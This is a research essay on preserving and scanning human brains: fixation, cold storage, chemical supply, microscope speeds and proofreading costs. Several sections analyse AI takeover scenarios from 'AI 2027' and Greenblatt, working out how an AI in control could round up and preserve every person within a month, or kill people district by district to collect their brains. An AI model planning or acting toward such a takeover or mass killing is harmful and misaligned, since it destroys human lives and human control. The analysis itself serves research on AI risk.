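Nectome also let an outside evaluator watch it preserve a rat, starting five minutes after the heart stopped. Pumping in the fluids took most of the nine-hour procedure. Half of the brain then went into storage at −32 °C, and the other half spent 12 hours in an oven at 60 °C, which should age tissue about as much as a week at room temperature. The evaluator chose samples at random and judged both halves traceable and almost equally well preserved. If this holds for human brains, preserved brains could probably be kept at room temperature for about a week if freezers were short.

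Nectome's team proposes long-term storage at about −35 °C. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the team's projection that key molecular structures would degrade by as little as 0.1% in roughly 6,000 years. This is hard to reconcile with the usual rule, cited by Song and Dever in *Brain Freeze*, that reaction speed halves for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, 6,000 years at −35 °C would cause as much degradation as about 130 years at 20 °C, and antibody staining can fade in fixed tissue within years. For the projection to hold, cold would probably have to slow the relevant reactions much more than that. Garrood and colleagues cite some evidence that it does, including fixed brain sections that kept their antibody staining for over 20 years in cryoprotectant at −20 °C.

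Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) describes Nectome's plan to offer the procedure to terminally ill people who use Oregon's assisted dying law. Most deaths aren't scheduled with a surgical team present, so the robots in *AI 2027* would have to reach nearly everyone within minutes of death to use this method. Preservation would be much easier in Greenblatt's account, because an AI that ignored the law could start while people's hearts were still beating, as Song did with the rabbit.

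### Soaking brains for cold storage

Brains reached too late for perfusion can still be stored cold, because fixation preserves the tissue while cryoprotectant soaks in. Garrood and colleagues tried this with three human brains, donated after delays of 46 to 117 hours. They kept the brains in formalin for at least a month and then in increasing concentrations of ethylene glycol, nearly always at 4 °C. CT scans showed that the cryoprotectant took about nine months to spread evenly, with white matter absorbing it most slowly. They then stored one brain at −20 °C for two months. It came out firm but not frozen, with no visible ice damage.

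The team used an electron microscope to check the process in small pieces of dog brain, but not in these human brains. In pieces that had soaked for less than a week, ice apparently left holes up to 10 micrometres wide in the white matter. The holes did not appear after a slower procedure that also used glutaraldehyde. Two people scored the images without knowing which pieces had been in the freezer, and found no significant difference between those pieces and ones that had stayed in fixative. With six samples in each group, the test could have detected only a large difference.

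### What physicians think of revival

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians. The survey described a patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose scans and biopsies showed that the brain's structure was intact down to its synapses, including the arrangement of key biomolecules. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% probability that the brain still held much of the information behind memory and personality, enough that some future technology might revive the patient.

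The question is about revival, which requires much more than a readable brain, so the answers are not estimates of whether the brain could be read. A physician who thinks memory depends on constant electrical activity would give a low answer however clear the scan was. The question also assumes excellent preservation, which leaves out the risk that fixative arrives too late or fails to reach a region.

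Neuroscientists had given a median probability of about 40% that at least some memories could be recovered from an ideally preserved brain. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, the survey's lead author says the gap arose because the neuroscientists were not asked directly about revival. He also acknowledges that he wants preservation to work. The physicians were making informed guesses about a technology that doesn't exist, and few of them are likely to have studied how brains store memories.

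They were more supportive of practical measures. About 71% thought doctors should be allowed to give dying patients heparin, which prevents clots, to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44% would allow preservation to begin after they lost consciousness but before their hearts stopped, and 29% would not.

### What one brain needs

Perfusion requires a pump and has to start quickly, while soaking mostly takes time. The brain's normal blood flow is about 750 millilitres a minute. Pumping fluid at a third of that rate would use about 15 litres an hour, though a machine could recirculate much of it. The soaking figures in the table come mainly from Garrood and colleagues' method, which used about 4 litres of pure ethylene glycol and 1.5 kilograms of sugar per brain.

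| Requirement | Perfusion, then cold storage | Soaking, then cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed after the heart stops | About 14 minutes, based on pigs | A few hours at room temperature or about a day refrigerated, with worse results in deep tissue (estimate) |
| Skilled work | 5 to 10 minutes of surgery, then supervision of the pump | Less than an hour to remove the brain (estimate), then a few changes of fluid |
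| Total processing time | About 9 hours in a rat, and possibly longer in a human | At least 1 month in fixative, then 9 months in cryoprotectant |
| Fluid | 15 litres per hour of pumping, or less with recirculation (estimate) | About 4 litres of fixative (estimate), then 10 litres of cryoprotectant solution |
| Storage space | About 2 litres, including the container (estimate) | About 2 litres once soaking is finished, or 6 litres in the original bath (estimate) |
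| Storage temperature | About −35 °C, or −135 °C if vitrified | −20 °C |

The simplest option is to leave out the cryoprotectant and keep the brain in a few litres of fixative at about 4 °C. This would probably preserve much of the wiring for decades, but lose more of the molecules.

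## How quickly could eight billion brains be preserved?

An AI with enough machines could preserve every living person's brain within a month, and the chemical industry already makes enough formaldehyde for the job. A slower pace reduces quality only slightly if people are still alive when their turn comes. If they all die on the same day, most brains will probably decay badly before a robot arrives.

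### Brains per second

The world has about 8.3 billion people. Preserving all their brains in 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, would mean preserving about 3,200 a second. If each person occupied a station (a pump, its fluids and surgical equipment) for five hours, or 18,000 seconds, about 58 million stations would have to run at once.

Five hours is an assumption. The real figure could be higher, since Nectome's full procedure took nine hours in a rat and a human brain may take longer. It could also be lower if each station did only part of the work. In *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (2025), Garrood, Keberle and colleagues pumped fixative into the brains of 77 body donors for an average of 20 minutes, then left the brains to soak. Including surgery, this approach might occupy a station for about an hour.

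| Time allowed | Brains per second | Multiple of today's death rate | Stations, at 1 hour each | At 5 hours | At 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 96,000 | 49,000 | 350 million | 1.7 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 30 days | 3,200 | 1,600 | 12 million | 58 million | 104 million |
| 1 year | 263 | 134 | 950,000 | 4.7 million | 8.5 million |
| 10 years | 26 | 13 | 95,000 | 470,000 | 850,000 |
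| Today's deaths only | 2 | 1 | 7,100 | 35,000 | 64,000 |

The last row uses the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day. Preserving everyone who dies would already require a large medical programme, and preserving the whole population in ten years would require one 13 times as large.

Removing the brain adds an average of 44 minutes, over half of it spent opening the skull, according to the 105 removals that Wolf, Beck and colleagues (2026) timed for *Brain extraction for fixed tissue banking*. Their most experienced technician averaged 29 minutes, and beginners settled at 30 to 40 minutes after five to ten cases. At the 44-minute average, a 30-day schedule would need 8.5 million people working at all times. Wolf and colleagues expect some automation only in the distant future, since even partly opening a rodent's skull by machine is expensive and difficult today.

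### Chemicals and storage

Wolf and colleagues put each brain in a 7.5-litre tub with about 4 litres of formalin. The weaker of their two solutions, 10% formalin, contains about 40 grams of formaldehyde per litre. At that strength, each brain needs about 160 grams of formaldehyde, and eight billion brains would need about 1.3 million tonnes.

World output is far larger. Energy Aspects' *Formaldehyde* reports that formaldehyde production used 23.2% of the 111.8 million tonnes of methanol made in 2024. A tonne of methanol yields at most 0.94 tonnes of formaldehyde, which gives an upper limit of about 24 million tonnes. Global Market Insights' *Formaldehyde Market Size & Share 2026-2035* puts the European Union's output at over 4 million tonnes, or about 30% of the world's, which implies a lower total of about 13 million tonnes. On these figures, existing factories make enough formaldehyde for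 everyone's brain in three to five weeks, or in twice that time if the stronger formalin is used.

Glutaraldehyde, the faster and firmer fixative, is much scarcer. Global Info Research's *Global Glutaraldehyde Sterilant Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* (2026) estimates output at 477,000 tonnes in 2025 and capacity at 620,000 tonnes. According to ATSDR, a US government health agency, manufacturers sell the chemical as solutions of 50% or less, so those tonnages may include water. If the 477,000 tonnes were all 50% solution, they would contain about 240,000 tonnes of pure glutaraldehyde.

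The amount of glutaraldehyde needed depends on how much fluid each brain takes. Circulating 15 litres of a 3% solution through every brain, without reusing it for the next person, would take 3.7 million tonnes. Garrood and colleagues delivered an average of only 1.16 litres of formalin per brain. The same volume of 3% glutaraldehyde would reduce the total to 290,000 tonnes, but the brains would then have to soak in formalin to complete their preservation.

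| Input | Per brain | For 8.3 billion brains | Compared with present industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde, for soaking | 160 g | 1.3 million tonnes | 3 to 5 weeks of world output |
| Glutaraldehyde, 15 litres at 3% | 450 g | 3.7 million tonnes | 8 to 16 years of world output |
| Glutaraldehyde, 1.16 litres at 3% | 35 g | 290,000 tonnes | 7 to 15 months of world output |
| Ethylene glycol, for cold storage | 4 litres | 37 million tonnes | Roughly a year of world output |
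| Storage in the original tubs | 7.5 litres | 62 million cubic metres | About 12 square kilometres of warehouse |

The warehouse figure assumes stacks 10 metres high and leaves half the floor for aisles. The brains alone would fill only about 10 million cubic metres. The initial cooling would not take much energy either. Cooling 8.3 billion two-litre packages from room temperature to −35 °C means removing about 1 terawatt-hour of heat, roughly equal to the electricity the world generates in 15 minutes.

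Present industry could therefore supply the formaldehyde, tubs and warehouses. It could also supply the ethylene glycol if the work took several years, and none would be needed if the brains stayed in formalin. Large volumes of glutaraldehyde would require new factories. The stations, and the skilled workers or robots to run them, would be the hardest to supply.

### If people are still alive

Greenblatt guessed that rounding people up would delay an AI by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI could preserve people as they arrived and finish within a month only if it had tens of millions of stations ready at the start.

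The preservation stations might have to be built first. The factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Suppose they made a million stations a month instead, and each one started work immediately. A station that takes five hours per person handles about 146 people a month, so after *t* months the stations would have preserved 146 × 1 million × *t*²/2 people. That reaches 8.3 billion after about 10.7 months. It would take about 14 months at nine hours per person, and about five months at one hour. To finish in one month at five hours per person, starting with no stations, the factories would have to make more than 100 million stations a month.

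So Greenblatt's "less than a year" is plausible even for an industry that has stopped growing, provided a station is no harder to build than a robot. "Less than a month" requires either a much larger industry or a stockpile of stations. Building the stockpile may barely delay the AI. Greenblatt suggested that an AI could expand at full speed until it had the capacity to build shelters, then pause only while it moved people into them. It could build stations during the same expansion.

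The AI could also put everyone in shelters first and preserve them later. The delay would then depend on transport, not on the number of stations. Moving 8.3 billion people in 30 days would take 277 million people a day, or 5.5 million full busloads of 50. If the AI instead preserved people where they lived, a 30-day schedule would provide one station for every 144 people, about one per village. Either way, a month looks possible for an AI with complete control, though large-scale resistance or hiding would slow it down.

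Some people alive at the start of a preservation programme would die while waiting their turn. At today's death rate, about 5 million people would die during a 30-day programme, 62 million during a one-year programme and 620 million over ten years. Most of them would be old or ill, so an AI could avoid many losses by preserving the old and the ill first. Over ten years, births at today's rate would also add more than a billion people to the queue.

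Preservation should be good, because the pumps could take over from the heart while it was still beating. But Garrood and colleagues note that perfusion of the brain is often uneven even in laboratory animals, and that diseased arteries can make it worse. A reasonable guess is that at least 90% of people would be preserved well enough for a scanner to trace most of their wiring, though this estimate extrapolates from animals, most of them young and healthy. Soaking could partly preserve regions the pumps missed.

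### If almost everyone has died

In *AI 2027*, robots start scanning brains only after the mass deaths of mid-2030. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Nectome's own account of its tests, gives a window of about 12 minutes after the heart stops to begin preservation, close to the 14 minutes in its pig study. It also shows two pig brains whose preservation started only a few minutes apart, one preserved well and the other badly. Nobody could reach more than a small fraction of eight billion bodies that quickly.

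The speed depends on the number of robots. If production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the factories would add about 32 million robots by mid-2030. *AI 2027* expects faster growth, and a doubling every three months would add about 270 million. If every robot did nothing but remove brains, at Wolf and colleagues' average of 44 minutes each, 32 million robots would finish in eight days and 270 million in just under one. With 32 million robots, every half-hour of travel per body would add more than five days.

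If everyone dies at about the same time and the robots work at a steady pace, the share of brains reached within any period is that period divided by the total collection time. The conditions in the table are the earlier estimates for a room at 22 °C.

| Time since death | Probable condition when reached | Share, if collection takes 1 day | 8 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 minutes | Perfusion still works reliably | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
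| 14 minutes to 1 hour | Nearly all wiring present, but vessels failing | 3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 6 hours | Most wiring, with more and more doubtful synapses | 21% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 6 to 24 hours | Declining to many axons and larger dendrites | 75% | 9% | 3% |
| 1 to 3 days | Declining to thick fibres and some cell bodies | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| Over 3 days | Probably no usable map | 0% | 63% | 90% |

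Even if robots collected every brain in a single day, only about a quarter would be in good condition when the robots arrived. With 32 million robots, the figure falls to about 3%, and most brains would yield no usable map.

These shares are probably too high. Most people live in the northern hemisphere, where mid-2030 is summer, and a brain at 30 °C decays about twice as fast as one at 22 °C. Decay also continues after a brain is reached, because fixative takes days to soak into the deepest tissue and pumping it in works poorly that long after death.

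Many of the donors in Garrood and colleagues' study had been dead for more than a day before fluid was pumped through their brains. In nearly all the brains, the fluid spread patchily. Large vessels were often clear while the capillaries around them were still full of blood, and results tended to be worse after longer delays. In 14 of 66 cases, tissue suddenly bulged out through the spinal canal, a sign of swelling. The cerebellum, which also decays fastest, received the least fluid. Soaking, alone or combined with pumping, would therefore work better for brains collected late.

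Leaving the brain in the skull while it soaks would save the robots time, but it seems to work badly. Wolf and colleagues soaked one brain in an opened skull and another after removal, using a tracer that shows up on CT scans. After five days the tracer had travelled several centimetres into the removed brain and had barely entered the other. The tracer's molecules are much larger than formaldehyde's, and a comparison of only two brains is weak evidence, but the difference was large.

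Packing heads in ice first would help more. If each head took five minutes, 32 million robots could pack everyone's in about 22 hours, then return for the brains over the next eight days. By the cooling rule used earlier, the last brains collected would have decayed about as much as brains left in a 22 °C room for 1.5 to 2.5 days, depending on when the ice arrived. Icing might save a partial map of many people who would otherwise leave none. At 10 kilograms per head, it would take 83 million tonnes of ice, plus more to replace what melted.

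In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 kills everyone at once, which would be a poor way to collect brains. If it cared about the records, it could instead kill people one district at a time, with robots already waiting beside each person. It chooses when to trigger its weapons, and by then the robots can overpower any resistance.

### People and brains out of reach

Some people would be missed at any speed, such as those in hidden bunkers, submarine crews and groups who live far from any road. If 10 million people stayed out of reach, that would be only about 0.1% of the population. When people are collected alive, remoteness mainly makes the last few take longer to find, but after a mass death their brains would also decay more in that time. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines, which could destroy their brains or leave them on the seabed. Car crashes and fires would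 destroy other brains, with nobody left to drive or put the fires out.

Removing a brain often damages it. In Wolf and colleagues' series, the saw or chisel cut into the brain in 62% of cases. The one cut they examined under a microscope was about 4.5 millimetres deep, with torn tissue beyond it. Each such cut would sever every fibre that crossed it. Speed did not seem to be the cause, since the fastest technician made slightly fewer cuts than average, so careful robots might avoid most of them. Soft tissue is harder to protect, and brains with little myelin, such as infants' brains, are soft even before they decay. One donor had tumour tissue stuck to a surgical mesh in the skull, and the technicians could not remove that part of the brain whole.

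A stroke or head injury can also destroy brain tissue years before death, and preservation can only save what is left. The World Health Organization estimated that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, about 0.7% of the world's population. In its later stages, dementia destroys large numbers of neurons and synapses. Some memories that a patient can't recall may still be stored in the brain, as seemed to be the case in mice whose lost memories Ryan and colleagues revived with light. But even perfect preservation can't save a memory if the connections that held it are already gone.

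## How long would it take to scan one human brain?

One of today's fastest suitable electron microscopes would need roughly 200,000 years to scan a preserved human brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. Faster light microscopes might cut that to between 10,000 and 70,000 years, but nobody has yet made them work on suitably prepared tissue. Splitting the work among many microscopes reduces the time almost in proportion, so scanning one brain in a year would take at least 10,000 of them. Chemically preparing the tissue takes days or weeks, however many machines are available.

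### Counting in scope-years

Scanning one human brain would take about 190,000 scope-years, where a scope-year is one microscope running without a break for a year. This estimate is based on a mouse brain, which has 1/2,400 of the volume. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 scope-years. They assume that each microscope covers 200 million voxels a second, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels 10 nanometres wide.

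No one has scanned a whole mouse brain this way, so the human figure is extrapolated from a projection for the mouse. It is also based on the highest effective speed in Zanichelli and colleagues' range. At the lowest, 100 million voxels a second, the total doubles to 380,000 microscope-years. The older 61-beam microscope that imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 326 days averaged about 67 million voxels a second, which would mean about 570,000 microscope-years.

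In the LICONN experiment, Tavakoli and colleagues used expansion microscopy to image 0.00095 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. Running continuously, the same microscope could cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take a little over 900,000 scope-years.

LICONN used an ordinary confocal microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the clear way to speed it up is to pair its chemistry with faster optics. The light-sheet microscope ExA-SPIM is an obvious candidate. At about 950 million voxels a second, 56 times the speed of LICONN's microscope, it would cut the total from 900,000 scope-years to about 16,000. Kording and colleagues list a range for ExA-SPIM that includes this speed, but figures from Collins and colleagues imply only about 230 million voxels a second, which would make the total about 66,000 scope-years.

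Voxel size is a bigger problem than speed. Shrinking ExA-SPIM's 1,000-nanometre voxels to the about 13 nanometres needed for tracing would require expanding the tissue 77-fold, compared with 16-fold in LICONN. The 16,000 figure therefore depends on a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and much finer resolution. Nobody has demonstrated such a microscope on tissue prepared like LICONN's.

The light-sheet design that images the top layer of a gel, dissolves that layer and moves down is a better basis for a low estimate. It has already run at about 700 million voxels a second, and its voxels would be small enough with 4.5-fold expansion. Collins and colleagues calculate that it would then need about 11,400 scope-years. This combination of speed and expansion is also untested, since the experiment expanded the tissue only twofold. Two other light-sheet designs would need 24-fold expansion, which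 multiplies the volume to be imaged by almost 14,000. They would take 373,000 and 545,000 scope-years, no better than the best electron microscopes.

| Method | Original tissue covered per scope-year (mm³) | Scope-years for a human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission electron, automated | 0.33 | 3.6 million | Measured on 1 mm³ |
| Scanning electron, 61 beams | 1.1 | 1.05 million | Measured on 1 mm³ |
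| Transmission electron, steered beam | 3.6 | 333,000 | Projected speed |
| Scanning electron, 91 beams | 6.3 | 190,000 | Projected speed |
| LICONN with a confocal microscope | 1.3 | 900,000 | Measured on 0.001 mm³ |
| LICONN chemistry with optics 56 times as fast | 75 | 16,000 | Untested combination |
| Gel-dissolving light sheet, 4.5-fold expansion | 106 | 11,400 | Untested combination |

The fastest measured rate is only about a fifth of the 91-beam projection, so an estimate based on measured rates alone would be about a million scope-years.

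### Steps that more machines can't shorten

If a laboratory cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and gave each block its own microscope, imaging would take 285 days at LICONN's speed, 58 days with 91-beam electron microscopes, or about five days with the hypothetical optics 56 times as fast as LICONN's. More microscopes would then help only if the laboratory cut smaller blocks, and each extra cut is another place where software could lose track of a fibre. Thin sections on tape are easier to divide among microscopes because they are already separate.

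The cutting can also be split among machines. According to Collins and colleagues, 200 machines making sections 3 millimetres wide would take 11.4 years to slice a human brain for electron microscopy. That is about 2,300 machine-years, much less than the imaging would take.

The steps of chemical preparation have to be done one after another. Expanding tissue takes four to five days from fixation to imaging, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In the LICONN protocol, the brain spends 8 to 12 hours in fixative after perfusion. Technicians then slice it and soak the slices for 6 to 8 hours to neutralise leftover fixative. Treatment with epoxides takes 3 hours, the first gel takes 2 hours to set, and the sample spends 100 minutes at 95 °C before it swells. Neutralising the first gel so that it won't bond to the next takes another two and a half hours. If the researchers want to label particular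 proteins, they leave the antibodies to soak in overnight.

Those times are for slices 50 micrometres thick. Tavakoli and colleagues also prepared 300-micrometre slices, which they soaked in the gel's ingredients for 75 to 90 minutes, roughly twice as long. They did not try blocks a millimetre thick. If soaking time rises with the square of the thickness, such a block would need 14 to 17 hours for that step based on the thicker slices, or 8 to 12 days based on the thinner ones. The shorter estimate is more likely because the thinner slices probably soaked for longer than they had to, but other steps would take longer too.

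All the blocks could go through the chemistry at the same time, and they would take up little space. A 1-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is 1.6 centimetres wide and has a volume of about 4 millilitres, so the whole brain would make about 5 cubic metres of gel. If a laboratory spread the work over a year and each block took five days to prepare, about 16,000 blocks would be in preparation at once, with a total volume of less than 70 litres.

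Molecular labels add more time. Labelling 20 proteins, four at a time, would mean staining and imaging the same block five times. At a day of staining and five days of imaging per round, this would take a month. Fixation can add another month if the brain has to soak instead of being perfused. A few weeks is therefore a realistic minimum for a whole brain with present chemistry, even with unlimited equipment. A scan of the wiring alone, in thin slices from a well-perfused brain, might take less.

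### Storing and processing the images

The raw images of one brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at 10-nanometre resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues put all the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes, so one uncompressed scan would have filled between an eighth and a sixth of it. Scanning the brain in a year would produce about 600 trillion bits a second. The network inside a Google data centre has carried more than 20 times as much. With the 128-fold compression that researchers have demonstrated, the rate would fall to about 5 trillion bits a second. Imaging in 30 colours, to show many molecules, would multiply the data rate by 30.

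Collins and colleagues estimate that storing a scan of one human brain would cost $2.3 billion at 2023 hard-disk prices, with 18-nanometre voxels and one byte per voxel. At the same prices, a scan with 10-nanometre voxels and two bytes per voxel would cost about $26 billion to store uncompressed, or $200 million after 128-fold compression. Backup copies would double or triple these costs.

Segmentation could cost much more than storage. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that in 2022, processing the images of a mouse brain would have taken 226 years on 1,000 GPUs, the chips also used to run AI models. By 2025, better software and chips had cut this to one or two years. If the work scales with brain volume, a human brain would take 2.4 million to 4.8 million GPU-years. At a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, that would cost $42 billion to $84 billion.

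By comparison, 11,400 of the gel-dissolving microscopes would cost about $3.4 billion, if each cost $300,000 as Collins and colleagues assume. If someone got those microscopes to work, computing would become the larger expense. Computing is also the expense most likely to fall, and another hundredfold improvement like the one since 2022 would bring it below $1 billion.

### Three hundred billion hours of proofreading

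Zanichelli and colleagues report that expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they proofread in the cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, proofreading the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. At the paper's rate of $10 an hour for outsourced proofreading, this would cost $3 trillion.

The average for a whole brain could be higher, because neurons in a small block lose many of their branches at its edges, so the reviewers were correcting incomplete cells. It could also be lower, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex took 40 hours, like a difficult mouse neuron, and each one in the cerebellum took half an hour, like a fly neuron, the total would be about 675 billion hours.

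Long fibres make the problem worse, because the chance of an error grows with every section. If software had a 0.001% chance of going wrong at each 40-nanometre section, an axon 1 centimetre long would contain 2.5 errors on average, and only about 8% of such axons would have none.

Software already does much of this work, but not nearly enough for a human brain. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain would cut 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, or 1.8 million person-years. An estimate based on its speed per volume of tissue, which Schons puts at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, is higher, at 18 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years. That 84-fold gain could make a mouse brain affordable, but a human brain requires software that needs almost no human help.

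Partial automation would still leave too much work for people. *Autoproof* reports that its software could achieve 90% of the value of one kind of guided proofreading in the male fly with 20% of the labor. Cutting 300 billion hours to a fifth would still leave 60 billion. In a second test, the software attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons without human help, which would have taken a person four years. These additions raised the share of connections with both cells known by only 1.3 percentage points.

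If software eventually does all the proofreading, that work becomes part of the computing cost. It could run on as many chips as were available, and it wouldn't need to finish at the same time as the scan.

### Forecasts of cost and date

The budget model in Schons's guide covers only mouse connectomes. It assumes a five-year project with $50 million worth of microscopes, 1,000 GPUs and staff who cost $150,000 a year each. The guide estimates that each mouse connectome after the first would cost $50 million to $75 million, or about $1 per neuron, if proofreading were nearly automatic.

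For humans, the guide suggests a threshold of 10 cents per neuron, or $8.6 billion for a whole brain. That is close to the roughly $10 billion that Schons gives for projects such as the James Webb Space Telescope. Schons's later essay uses a stricter threshold of one cent per neuron. Both thresholds are below what Schons estimates a human connectome would cost at current prices for equipment and storage, with proofreading essentially automated. That estimate is about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

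Those sums come from multiplying the mouse figures by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But imaging, storage and segmentation depend on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Multiplying the guide's mouse figures by 2,400 would put even the later scans at $120 billion to $180 billion.

Schons forecasts dates for emulations, not scans. The optimistic forecast has a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. The human emulation could easily cost ten times as much or arrive 20 to 50 years later, almost at the end of the century. Schons reasons that costs must fall about a thousandfold between the mouse and human emulations. This would take about 20 years if costs halved every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, or less than a decade if they fell as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing.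 If the mouse emulation came in the mid-2030s, costs would have to fall faster than Moore's law for the human one to arrive before the mid-2050s.

In early 2025, Collins and colleagues thought expansion and light-sheet microscopy might make a human connectome feasible between about 2050 and 2075, but they called this estimate highly uncertain. They thought electron microscopy was unlikely to produce one for a very long time.

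Schons also sets a demanding standard for a faithful emulation, which must have a verified wiring diagram, many cell types, detailed neuron models, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, timing accurate to a millisecond and a virtual body. But it doesn't have to reproduce a particular person, and Schons expects the first ones to blend data from many people.

A record of one person could therefore come earlier than these dates, because nobody has to turn the scan into a working model. It could also come later, because data from other people can't replace the memories in a damaged or missing piece of that person's brain.

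## How much could a superintelligent system speed this up?

A superintelligent system would probably need only a few months of research before it could record human brains well, and it could use much less hardware per brain than today's laboratories do. It could also build that hardware faster, though estimates of how fast industry could grow range from doubling every year or two to doubling every few weeks. Faster thinking would help least with the biology, because it wouldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue any faster.

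### The wait for cells, mice and chemistry

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates how long a first human emulation would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote the memo with a lot of help from an AI model. He assumes that superintelligent AI would make software work such as segmentation and proofreading almost free. The remaining work is physical, and most of it has to happen in sequence.

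The longest step is learning how neurons respond and change with experience. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, chemically preserve them and read out their molecules. Neurons take one to three months to mature. Binder thinks this step would take three to six months with two batches, one to work out the rules and one to check them, and up to a year with three or four. A trial on mice would add two to four months, and so would the first human scan. Those ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder puts the total at about six months if everything goes right, and says it could easily exceed a year.

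Much of that time goes into making an emulation run, which a record doesn't have to do.

| Step | Binder's estimate | Does a record need it? | Could simulation replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | No, if the tissue or enough molecular detail survives | Mostly, with much better algorithms, but Binder expects at least one batch of real cells as a check |
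| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Only to find out whether the scan captures enough | Partly, since chemistry on real tissue still needs testing |
| Scan the first human | 2–4 months | Yes | No |

Binder wants the mouse trial in case the scan misses something important, but keeping some of the preserved tissue removes most of that risk. An AI could then test the imaging on small pieces of human tissue and compare the results with electron microscope images of similar pieces. It could try thousands of recipes in parallel, so it might need only a few rounds of a week or two each. If that guess is right, the first human recording would take three to six months, including Binder's two to four months for the scan.

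The choice of preservative can't be postponed in the same way, because fixation loses some molecules that might turn out to matter. Animal experiments could reduce this risk but would bring back some of the delay.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace many of the experiments on living neurons. Binder estimates that, with current methods, one simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. He expects a superintelligent system to improve the simulation algorithms a lot, whereas it can do little about how fast a neuron matures.

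AI can already run some kinds of biology experiment. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed successive rounds of tests for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making proteins outside cells by about 40%. Those reactions suit automation because they take hours and involve little more than moving liquids. Expansion microscopy also consists largely of liquid changes, but someone has to handle slices of tissue thinner than a sheet of paper without tearing them. General-purpose robots are still some way from being able to do this. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what they can do.

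The delay might not matter in a takeover. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, two and a half years before the robots scan anyone's brain, so even Binder's slower estimates would fit within that gap.

### How far microscopes are from their limits

Today's microscopes use far more energy than the physics of imaging requires. The 25/*C*² rule that Howells and colleagues used for X-rays also applies to electrons. If a stained membrane differs from its surroundings by half, the contrast *C* is 0.5 and each voxel needs 100 electrons. At a typical energy of 1,500 electronvolts each, those electrons together carry 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels of 10 nanometres, so the beams would have to deliver about 29 million joules, or 8 kilowatt-hours.

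Light is less efficient, because most of it passes through the tissue without exciting any dye. Suppose a camera needs 100 photons from each LICONN-sized voxel, the lens and camera catch one photon in ten, and the dye absorbs one in 100,000 of the photons that enter the voxel. The laser then has to supply 100 million photons per voxel, or about 5,000 kilowatt-hours for the whole brain. A light sheet would use less energy, because the same light passes through many voxels.

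| | Electron microscope | Light microscope with LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming particles per voxel | 100 | 100 million |
| Beam energy for one brain | 8 kWh | 5,000 kWh |
| Scope-years at present speeds | 190,000 | 900,000 |
| Assumed power of one microscope | 10 kW | 1 kW |
| Electricity for one brain | 17 billion kWh | 8 billion kWh |

Electron microscopes use about two billion times the minimum energy, and light microscopes more than a million times. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but the gaps are so large that more precision would hardly matter. Nearly all of that electricity runs pumps, motors, cooling and computers. An instrument's speed depends much more on how many voxels it can image at once, and on how long it sits idle, than on its energy use.

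The easiest gain would come from eliminating idle time. The 91-beam electron microscope's burst speed is about 18 times its best average speed, so running it at burst speed all the time would cut 190,000 microscope-years to about 10,600, without any new physics.

Scanning even faster would take more beams, because the electrons in a beam repel one another and a beam that carries too much current loses focus. At half a nanoampere per beam, imaging a brain in a month would take about 15 million beams. Machines that draw the patterns for computer chips already use more than 200,000 beams each, though those beams are weaker and don't form images. Cutting would then become the bottleneck, because slicing one brain takes about 2,300 machine-years at present speeds.

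Fluorescent dyes also leave room for much faster imaging. A dye molecule can absorb a photon, emit another and be ready again within several billionths of a second, so ten molecules could emit the 1,000 photons needed from a voxel in less than a microsecond. A microscope that lit up ten million voxels at a time, for ten microseconds each, would image a trillion voxels a second, about a thousand times the speed of the best light-sheet designs. One such microscope could scan a human brain in about 15 years, and 180 of them could do it in a month. Each would need a camera, or an array of cameras, that could read a trillion pixels a second. Counting a device with such an array as one microscope is somewhat arbitrary, but it could still take much less material and labour than a thousand separate ones.

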